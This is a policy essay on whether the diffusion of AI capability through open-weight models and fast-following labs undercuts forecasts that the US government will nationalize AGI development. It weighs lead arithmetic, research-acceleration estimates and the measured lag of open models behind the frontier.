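# Does the spread of AI capability defeat the forecast that governments will nationalize AGI development?

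## The takeover forecast and the objection from diffusion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad cognitive ability at or above the human level. Private companies, most of them American, lead its development. Some forecasters expect governments to take over this work once they grasp what AGI could do in war, much as the US government took charge of atomic research in the 1940s. The objection from diffusion is that a state gains little by seizing a few companies if many firms can build nearly the same systems and anyone can download models that are months behind the best.

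### Weights, compute and copying

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjust the weights until its answers improve. Anyone who has the resulting file and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training, and a copy works as well as the original. The hardware is expensive, since the largest models need racks of specialised chips. Compute is the usual word for those chips and the hours they run. A developer needs compute both to train a model and to answer its users.

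The frontier is the highest level of capability reached so far, counting only publicly released models unless stated otherwise. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train models at or near that level.

When someone types a question into ChatGPT, a closed model answers it from a data centre, and the user never receives the model's weights. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and modify them. The Chinese lab DeepSeek did this with its R1 model in January 2025. A government can shut off a closed model by ordering the developer to do so, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

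A competitor can also learn from a closed model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Competitors can also learn methods directly from research papers. Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from its first developer to others, and the lag is the time between the ability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a follower's.

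### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known takeover forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on an OpenAI team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than their human supervisors. He says OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 after he shared a security memo with its board. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay with many predictions tied to specific years. Its chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, predicts some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

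Aschenbrenner expected startling jumps in ability by 2025 or 2026, with AI bringing big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. In his forecast, officials become frightened around 2026 or 2027. The trigger might be a model that helps novices make biological weapons, a model that hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading American labs. The project then starts, the labs merge, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. By 2028 or 2029 AI systems are rapidly automating AI research, and superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, arrives by 2030.

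He does not expect the government to move early or well. He compares its likely response to Covid in early 2020, when American officials went from dismissing the danger to shutting down the country within weeks. He also cites the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. If governments behave like this, a year without a takeover is weak evidence against a takeover the next year, so the forecast is hard to test before its deadline.

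*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog essay, offers a partial test of his predictions by scoring them on evidence up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technical predictions had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones were not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, no coalition of democracies had formed, and US export controls on AI chips had loosened, although he had expected them to tighten. The essay rightly treats these results as provisional, since some deadlines run to 2028 and beyond. It also notes that Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund that may profit from the policies he recommends.

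Aschenbrenner's reasons matter more for the objection than his dates do. The first is security, which he thinks is almost a sufficient reason by itself. Anyone who stole the weights would have a copy of the superintelligence, and he doubts that any private company could withstand an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence. Defence on that scale would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of data centres, some of which only a government can provide. The second reason is the chain of command. Superintelligence would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, and he thinks leaving it under a chief executive's control would be as absurd as giving a chief executive the nuclear arsenal. The labs' own checks do not reassure him. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within five days.

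Aschenbrenner's safety argument is that companies racing one another may skip precautions, while a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to, for instance, delay a risky training run for three months. Rival firms would struggle to agree on such a delay, and he considers ordinary regulation too slow when the situation changes every week. His other two reasons concern foreign threats. A merged effort would pool researchers and chips to preserve a lead over China, and he thinks even a few months' lead could decide a war. A state could also enforce non-proliferation, keeping Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to build new weapons. He would pair enforcement with an offer, modelled on the nuclear treaties, to share the peaceful benefits with countries that give up their own projects.

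Aschenbrenner anticipated the diffusion objection and answered it in a footnote. He wrote that two or three developers would lead, because training clusters would soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars and companies had stopped publishing their key methods. He expected open models to follow a couple of years behind. The forecast therefore depends on an assumption about the structure of the industry, which would be weaker if many developers were at the frontier or if open models lagged by only months.

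Aschenbrenner says the project could be literal nationalization but need not be. He expects something closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud companies and the government. He says the labs might agree to merge, and puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks. He insists that his main claim is descriptive. He thinks the project is coming whether or not the government proves competent to run it.

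### Nationalization and soft nationalization

Nationalization means state ownership of AI development or direct state command over it. In soft nationalization, ownership stays private and the state exercises control through contracts, access rights, licences or orders. As a rough test, it is nationalization if an official decides what to train next, even if shareholders keep their shares, and soft nationalization if the company decides within limits that an official sets. Aschenbrenner's joint venture probably counts as nationalization, because he describes it as functionally a project of the national security state.

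The levers available to a government cover most of what a lab does:

| Area | Levers |
|---|---|
| Management | Monitoring of daily operations; a direct say in running the lab; joint projects with government agencies |
| Operations | Limits on large-scale research; vetting of customers; limits on particular uses; control over the allocation of compute |
| Security | Restrictions on staff who might work for rival countries; classification of research; compulsory cybersecurity practices; containment of deployed models |
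| Finance | Purchase of shares; regulation of profits; special tax treatment |

A government can combine these and tighten them one at a time, so the boundary between regulation and nationalization is unclear. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects the United States to escalate roughly in stages. The government would first seek information through reporting, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. Officials would then gain a say over risky deployments and the release of weights. Operational integration would follow, with classified development and government priority over hardware and power. Seizure would become a serious option only if these steps proved inadequate or a crisis broke out.

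The essay's case for the slow route is practical. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly, and the labs are tied up in cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products. These obstacles would probably shrink as alarm grew, because officials who believed that superintelligence was a year away would look hard for a legal way to take over the labs. The obstacles are therefore a better reason to expect a delayed takeover than to expect none.

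A minority shareholding fits the scheme badly because it gives the state ownership without control. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested giving US sovereign funds 5 percent of each leading AI company. President Trump had spoken favorably of partial public ownership a month earlier, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. A 5 percent holding would bring the state money and perhaps information, but by itself it would not let an official stop a training run. The government may still have larger ambitions. It now owns stakes in 40 companies, and Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, reads those purchases as bids for control.

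By December 2026 the US government had not taken command of any frontier lab, but it had become more involved. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The order asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes this request as voluntary. The administration has since finalized the framework for these previews, according to an official cited in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Also in June, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that provides for outside evaluators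 and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it self-regulation, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. When TIME asked Trump about federal stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", as Stan (2026) reported on 1 October in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. These developments belong mostly to the visibility stage, though some, such as the Fable 5 restriction and Anthropic's $200 million defence contract, go beyond it.

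### The objection, step by step

The objection targets the comparison between AGI development and the Manhattan Project. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* argues that the two differ in excludability, the power of whoever has a thing to keep others from having it. An atomic bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and states can guard both. But anyone can copy a model's weights without limit once they leak, and training methods spread through papers and reverse engineering. The essay's main example is DeepSeek's R1, which matched the reasoning ability of OpenAI's earlier o1 model on a much smaller budget. According to the essay, DeepSeek did this by reproducing the work, without stealing anyone's weights. Guards and vetting can prevent theft, but they can't stop a competent rival from learning from published research.

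Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Many firms are near the frontier.
2. Open-weight models reach the frontier's capabilities within months.
3. Copying and publication carry those capabilities onward to other developers.
4. A takeover is worthwhile only if it secures exclusive control of the most capable AI.
5. So seizing a few labs is pointless.

Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims that can be true to different degrees. Together they support an unstated step in the argument, that a state holding a few labs would not have exclusive control, or would not have it for long. The duration matters because anyone who shares Aschenbrenner's view that a few months could decide a war can accept that others would catch up within several months and still reject the conclusion. The premises also fit released models best. Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model from the public and gave access only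 to selected organisations. Outsiders cannot download such a model, and they cannot distill it unless they obtain its outputs.

A takeover may also encourage diffusion. The Cairo Review argues that if Washington can delay or withdraw American models at its discretion, foreign governments and companies have a new reason to build on Chinese open-weight models, which no American official can switch off. That would strengthen the objection, since the attempt at control would increase the use of models outside that control. This was a prediction when the essay appeared, and it concerns who adopts the followers' models more than how good those models are.

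Premise 4 is a claim about what governments want, so measuring the lag cannot settle it. For example, a state might take over a lab to end a chief executive's sole control of a dangerous system, and a rival's equally good model would not obviously defeat that purpose.

### Would fail, or will not happen

If all five steps hold, a takeover of a few labs would fail. Forecasting that governments will not attempt one requires further premises. Officials would have to know how far the capability had spread, want only exclusive control, and base their decision on whether a takeover would achieve it.

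None of this is safe to assume. Officials may misjudge the lag, or panic after an attack and act without considering it. They may also act for other reasons. In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review describes this as a dispute over who sets the limits on military use, and it happened even though other capable models existed. Trump has also talked about public shares in AI companies, an idea someone could support without believing that the state could keep the technology to itself.

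Step 5 therefore weakens the advice that a government should take over the labs much more than it weakens the prediction that one will. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and a failed takeover would still fit his forecast. A government might also decide that the legal fight looked too expensive and forgo a takeover that would have worked.

Accepting step 5 also doesn't commit officials to leaving the industry alone. They might decide that controlling a few labs would not be enough, and try instead to control computing power, or everyone who trains, hosts or publishes capable models.

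## What a takeover could achieve when others are close behind

A government that takes over AI development to keep a capability from others needs exclusive control of the most capable AI for as long as it wants them to go without that capability. It doesn't need exclusive control to get reliable models for its army, so the diffusion objection's assumption that a takeover must bring such control holds for some goals but not all.

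### Which aims need exclusivity

Keeping a capability from others is the hardest aim to achieve. If officials want to stop novices from getting help with biological weapons, a single open-weight model that can provide that help is enough to defeat the effort, however good the government's own model is. Seizing the leading labs would then delay access only for about as long as open-weight models lag behind those labs. This temporary delay would have some value if vaccine makers could use those months to prepare.

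A takeover may still be valuable if it prevents only some rival AGI projects. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, favours fewer projects because each one is another opportunity for an accident or malicious use. On that view, cutting the number from twenty to five helps, even without reaching one. In the essay's historical comparisons, governments dramatically slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, moderately slowed that of missile technology, and failed to control cryptography. The essay also concedes that if many countries approached AGI at similar levels, all of their governments would have to coordinate.

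A government that wants AI for its military needs only capable models and some assurance that the supplier won't withdraw them, regardless of what anyone else has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes how the United States controls Lockheed Martin, Boeing and similar companies without owning them. The government is their main customer, grants or refuses security clearances, and places its own staff in their factories. Under the Defense Production Act, it can also make companies disclose capabilities and prioritize its orders. The spread of AI capability strengthens the government's position, because a lab that refuses the Pentagon's terms is easier to replace when several others sell models that are nearly as good. A takeover could secure access, but it would be unnecessary unless one lab had a clear lead and refused to sell.

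A government can also control a lab's dangerous decisions when other labs have similar capabilities, but controlling one lab doesn't give it control over the others. If five American labs were at the same level, the US government would have to control all five, and a Chinese lab would still be out of its reach.

A state might even be safer with several strong labs. *Situational Awareness* raises the possibility that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government, and the danger is greatest when nobody else has a comparable system. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) applies similar reasoning to officials. A single project would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and its close ties to the government would make it easier for a small group to seize permanent control. Mainly for this reason, Forethought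 tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good. A takeover moves dangerous decisions from executives to officials and may also weaken the checks on those officials.

Only some of the safety benefits of a takeover depend on the state having capabilities that others lack. Government control could stop American labs from racing one another, whatever happened abroad. Forethought doubts that this gain would be large. Teams inside a merged project could still race, regulation could restrain separate labs, and competitors have reasons to inspect one another's systems and publish safety research. Pausing is harder, because anyone who doesn't pause can catch up. With a four-month lead, a state could take one three-month delay of the kind Aschenbrenner imagines and still be a month ahead.

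### Tabarrok's comparison with electricity

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, argues that a state can keep its military advantage without exclusive control of advanced AI. He accepts Aschenbrenner's premises that spending on AI will grow enormously, that this will produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential in military competition. He says electricity met similar conditions. It spread fast, gave its users great advantages, and was used to make every tank and missile. Yet private firms developed it and still produce most of it, and no government set up a Manhattan Project for it. He says much the same about explosives, steel, computing and the internet.

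His explanation is that a state can leave the early stages of production to an open industry and keep only the last few steps secret. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a country with both still can't build one without the blueprints and the particular engineers. He considers nuclear weapons an outlier because governments directly oversee so much of their supply chain.

Tabarrok applies this to AI using Aschenbrenner's idea of "unhobbling", the gains from giving a trained model tools, background information and a way of working through a task. On SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2 percent, while the coding agent Devin solved 14 to 23 percent by wrapping a model in additional software, or scaffolding. If much of a model's usefulness comes from what the user adds, the military can buy the same raw model as everyone else and keep its additions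 secret. It has long experience guarding that kind of information. Tabarrok grants that the argument fails if AGI is a single system that can complete any task on command, because governments would then fight hard to lock everyone else out.

The software figures are from 2024, and models have since come closer to doing a worker's job on their own. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, although they failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models. An army would still gain from adding its own data and plans to such an agent, but a rival who obtained the same agent would have much less left to build than someone who obtained GPT-4 in 2024.

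Tabarrok's critics think he is wrong about where the secrets are. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* points out that scaffolding is cheap, and that their own start-up built effective scaffolding with a few engineers in a few months. The commenter compares the hard part, making the chips and assembling a $100 billion cluster, to enriching isotopes for a bomb, and says the electricity industry had no such choke point. Aaron Scher, replying to Tabarrok on another forum, would restrict both training and adaptation but concentrate on whichever was more expensive or easier to keep from others. He wasn't sure which that was, because training a model then cost more than adapting it, but bringing AI into an entire economy also looked very expensive. These replies give a state good reason to guard weights and chips, though it might do so without owning the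 labs.

The history of electricity also supports Tabarrok less than it first seems to. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of how general-purpose technologies change military strength, finds that electricity did this partly through a wide range of military applications, such as communications, and partly by making industry more productive, which increased capacity for military production. Secrecy in the last few steps can protect a particular weapon, but a rival with equally good models would still get the industrial gains. The same history counts against a takeover that kept the best models inside government, since a country gets those gains by using the technology widely.

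*Most Technologies Aren't Races* adds that nobody won the electricity race in any lasting way. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and all developed countries now have electricity. The argument supposes that AI is no more important than electricity or cars, which Aschenbrenner rejects. He puts AGI closer to nuclear weapons than to the internet and thinks the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He too expects a private civilian industry eventually, much as Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. He and Tabarrok disagree mainly about who will be in charge during the first years.

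### Why a short lead might be enough

Aschenbrenner's claim that months could decide a war holds only if a state can turn better AI into power before others catch up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sketches how this might happen. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project that had it might automate almost the whole economy, build an army very rapidly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or sabotage their AI projects. Forethought calls this speculative and says it depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated progress is. It also lists the possibility that bottlenecks slow everything down and competitors soon catch up. Meanwhile, other countries could threaten war, or withhold chipmaking components until they received the model weights.

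By any ordinary standard, four months seems too short to build factories and an army, but it is long enough for a hacking campaign. The advantage would therefore probably appear first in uses that need little new equipment.

A state may also want control of the best system even if others have the second best. When two systems work directly against each other, as when one attacks a network and the other defends it, a modest difference in quality can decide the outcome. In such contests, a state can benefit from a small lead while it lasts, even with many others close behind. The second-best system is often good enough for planning supplies.

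AI that does AI research could make a small lead grow. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. Electricity has no such loop, because power stations don't design better power stations. AISI's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, calls the loop recursive self-improvement when it needs no human intervention, and warns that progress could slow down as well as speed up. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* suggests that if the loop is strong, the first state to have it might secure itself permanently and dictate terms to every other state.

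Another commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* thinks the same prospect could make a government takeover fail. The first AI that alarms officials may also be the first that can do AI research. By then enough chips, methods and models may have spread for everyone to catch up within a year, and the government may fail to use that year well. Officials would have more time if AI first learned to do many ordinary jobs and learned to do research only after much more expensive training. Events have not followed that order very closely, because the coding agents of 2026 do both ordinary software work and parts of AI research.

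### The arithmetic of a lead

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much depends on relative speed. Suppose a leader is L months ahead of its followers and from then on moves r times as fast as they do. Each month the leader gains r months' worth of follower progress while the followers gain one. After t months, the gap in months of follower progress is:

gap = L + (r − 1)t

With L = 4, this gives:

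| r | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Measured lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Followers 2 ahead | None |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.25 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 8 |

At r = 0.5, which might describe a state project that loses many of its staff, the lead disappears after 8 months. At r = 2, it quadruples in a year.

The last column gives the calendar time between the leader reaching a capability level and the followers reaching it. At r = 2, followers in month 12 reach the level the leader reached in month 4, so the measured lag is 8 months. At their own pace, however, they would need another 16 months to reach the leader's month-12 level. This measure therefore understates how far behind the followers are when the leader is pulling ahead.

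The formula keeps r constant, but methods for speeding up research can spread too. Suppose the leader doubles its pace and the followers learn to do the same 4 months later. In those 4 months, the gap grows from 4 to 8 months of progress at the old rate. At their new rate, the followers cover that gap in 4 months, so the lag is again 4 months. To keep increasing its lead, the leader must either prevent its methods from spreading or continue finding new ways to accelerate.

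Even then, the followers would be further behind in capability than before, because each month now brings twice as much progress. For a government that wants a military advantage, that capability gap may matter more than the number of months.

### Evidence on how fast the leaders are moving

Much of the early evidence on AI-accelerated research came from the labs' own staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. In a poll of 130 research staff that March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* questions such numbers, citing an outside estimate of 1.6 times and a METR study in which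 software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

Progress also rises less than staff productivity, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated earlier in 2026 that engineering was going 1.6 times as fast but AI progress overall only about 1.15 times as fast.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, later got much closer access, placing staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, they compared recent progress with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence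 interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so messier work may have sped up less. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate.

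Anthropic itself had been more cautious in August, when it said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. OpenAI's evidence is similar but less precise. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in coding and experiments.

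None of these figures is r, which compares a leader with its followers over the same period. METR compared Anthropic with its own past. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers, but that is not r either. METR said the difference could arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

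Followers have been speeding up too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently driven by reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Many developers, including DeepSeek, now make reasoning models, and if everyone speeds up equally, r stays at 1. Outside developers can also use a leader's public models for their own engineering. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Anthropic's public models may help engineers more than OpenAI's internal ones do. If so, some outsiders could be gaining more speed than OpenAI.

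The row for r = 1.25 in the table shows how this would affect a lead if the leader's pace doubled while its followers' pace rose 1.6 times. An r above 1 is plausible for a lab that uses better models for its own research than it sells, and secrecy about methods would push r higher. r could stay at 2 for a year, but these measurements do not show that it would.

The argument for expecting more is that gains compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Capability depends on training compute multiplied by improvements in methods. If compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra then assumes that research labour and experimental compute contribute equally to new methods, so the rate of discovery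 varies with the square root of each. Doubling or tripling that rate through labour alone therefore requires four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as research advances, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI currently multiplies research labour by about ten.

As the models improve, they should speed up researchers further, and Cotra says a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's report similarly and stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If they are right, a four-month lead in late 2027 could mean a far larger difference in ability than it did in 2025. This is the best reason to think a takeover could secure something valuable even with others close behind.

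However, a takeover would itself change r. In Cotra's simple model, a project that lost three quarters of its research labour would discover new methods at half the previous rate. Quadrupling its computing power for experiments would make up the loss. Forethought's 2024 note leaves open how such effects would balance. Merging the labs would pool their chips, but it would also bring more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation. China might respond by merging its own projects, possibly more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to try to slow the American project.

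Even a temporary disruption could leave the project with a much smaller lead than it would otherwise have had. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the leader starts four months ahead and that reorganisation holds it to r = 0.5 for six months, after which it runs at r = 2 for six months. It ends the year 7 months ahead, when it would have been 16 months ahead had it run at r = 2 throughout. A government that takes over a lab to exploit a fast-growing lead therefore has reason to leave the research teams largely alone, which makes soft nationalization more attractive for this aim than full state command.

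### Public ownership when models are nearly interchangeable

Close competition can also be a reason for nationalization. In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the US government should take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Their argument starts from much the same facts as the diffusion objection. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models behave much alike, which pushes prices down, and open-source and Chinese competitors a few months behind give their models away. The labs may therefore never earn a lasting profit, even though their products are useful to many people.

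Schneier and Sanders propose splitting each company in two. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. The public could then have open models trained on properly licensed data and free of advertisers' influence. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

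This aim does not require exclusivity, just as a public water company does not fail when the next town also has water. It also differs from the takeover that Aschenbrenner forecasts. Schneier and Sanders regard artificial general intelligence as a fanciful goal and want the public labs to focus on usefulness instead. They would also cut pay to civil-service levels and accept that unhappy employees would leave. That might suit a public service, but it could produce the low r that would ruin a project meant to stay ahead of China.

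The argument also depends on the companies failing commercially, which may not happen. In June both filed to sell shares to the public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. And if good models are free, a government could run an open-weight model on its own computers as a public service, without buying either company. The remaining reason to take over the labs, which Schneier and Sanders also give, is that their teams would otherwise break up and the country would lose their future work. That is a better reason for a rescue than preserving access to the models.

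A government that mainly wants money, by contrast, can take a share of the profits without exclusive control of the technology, but cheap rivals leave less profit to take.

### Bostrom's alternative to nationalization

Nick Bostrom proposes spreading ownership through the stock market. In his open global investment model, one or more AGI companies remain private, sell shares to people and governments around the world, and follow the host government's rules. The host promises, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalize them or impose confiscatory taxes. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20 percent per country, and data centres in several countries would make a seizure harder. Bostrom considers the industry of June 2025 a rough approximation of the model, so he mainly advises governments not to move further away from it.

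He first argues that a US national project would exclude the roughly 95.8 percent of the world's population who aren't American from ownership and influence. He measures the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 if all Americans held equal stakes and nobody else held any, while he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global ownership of shares. By this measure, ownership of a nationalized project would be somewhat more unequal than ownership of the stock market, and taxes on the companies' profits would spread the benefits of private development further.

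The comparison is useful, but it treats money and influence as one thing. Bostrom's own example includes founders' shares with a thousand votes each, which could leave control in very few hands even if profits spread widely. An American voter also has some say over a national project without buying anything. Bostrom replies that democratic control might not survive in practice. During the atomic project, only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death.

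Wide investment would also give foreign elites something to lose from sabotage or an all-out race. Bostrom expects this to make rival projects only modestly less urgent under present conditions. He doesn't claim that China would give up its own projects, since Washington could still withhold the best systems from foreigners. But even a modest reduction supports his comparison, because an American state project would give rivals stronger reasons to build their own.

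Bostrom's model is less helpful to a government when decisions are dangerous. He accepts that ordinary rule-making would be too slow if AI advanced very rapidly, and suggests regular meetings with an official task force, government representatives inside the company, or a formal public-private partnership. If there are several leading companies and one declines to build a harmful product, another may build it for profit. Bostrom thinks this gives people who want the government and the lead developer to have real influence a reason to prefer a single company, or very few. If officials were closely embedded in the company, his model would be close to soft nationalization, though the company would still have private owners, whom the state had promised not to dispossess.

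Those promises would be hardest to keep if one company became enormously profitable. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be more exposed to seizure than arms makers, because they could earn huge windfalls while employing few people and taking the blame for lost jobs. Diffusion would make seizure less tempting by holding profits down, but it would also make the shares worth less to the foreign governments and investors whose support is supposed to protect the companies.

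## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The diffusion objection's second premise is that open-weight models reach the frontier's capabilities within months. Most measurements put the best open-weight models released in 2026 two to eight months behind. Aschenbrenner expected a lag of a couple of years, so the evidence favours the objection on this point. The difference between two months and eight still matters, because seizing the leading labs would delay others' access to those capabilities by only about the length of the lag.

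### How to compute a lag

Measuring how far one model trails another requires a common scale. A single benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) doesn't provide one for long, because early models fail almost everything on a hard benchmark and later models get almost everything right on an easy one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era and that it is a mistake to measure all past models with one set of tasks.

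Evaluators therefore combine many benchmarks statistically. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a government body that tests AI models. It borrows a method from school exams called item response theory, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

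A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results. This lets it place a new model that has taken only the newer tests on the same scale as an old one, provided enough other models have taken both older and newer tests.

The research group Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 on this index at its launch in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

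On such a scale, an open-weight model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score. For example, the Chinese lab Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. The first closed model to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scored about 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release.

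This calculation treats the scores as exact, but they are uncertain. Epoch recomputes the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples, so an open model can count as level even if its score is somewhat lower. Under this rule, the average lag between January and May 2026 was four months. With the same models and tests, requiring the open model to have the higher score would have given an average of six months.

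The measured lag also depends on the day it is measured. Between open-weight releases the lag grows by one day every day, and it drops when a better open model comes out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December, when it was still the best open model. A lag measured at release is the low point of this cycle, so an average over every day, like Epoch's, will be higher.

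### Estimates of general capability

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 3 months, or about 7 index points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026 it reported a lag of 4 months and 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The increase is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the earlier figure averages almost three years, from January 2023 to October 2025, while the later figure covers only five months and has a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

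According to a separate Epoch AI estimate comparing countries, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. This average is longer than the open-weight one mainly because the two estimates track different trailing models. Some of the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024 were American, such as Meta's Llama series, and they shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. The Chinese figure also includes closed models.

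The Chinese lag is more useful than the overall open-weight lag for assessing a US takeover, because Washington could order American companies to stop publishing weights but could not order Moonshot to. The distinction matters less now that the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka found that on 3 December 2026 the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A ban on American open weights would therefore not have changed the overall lag.

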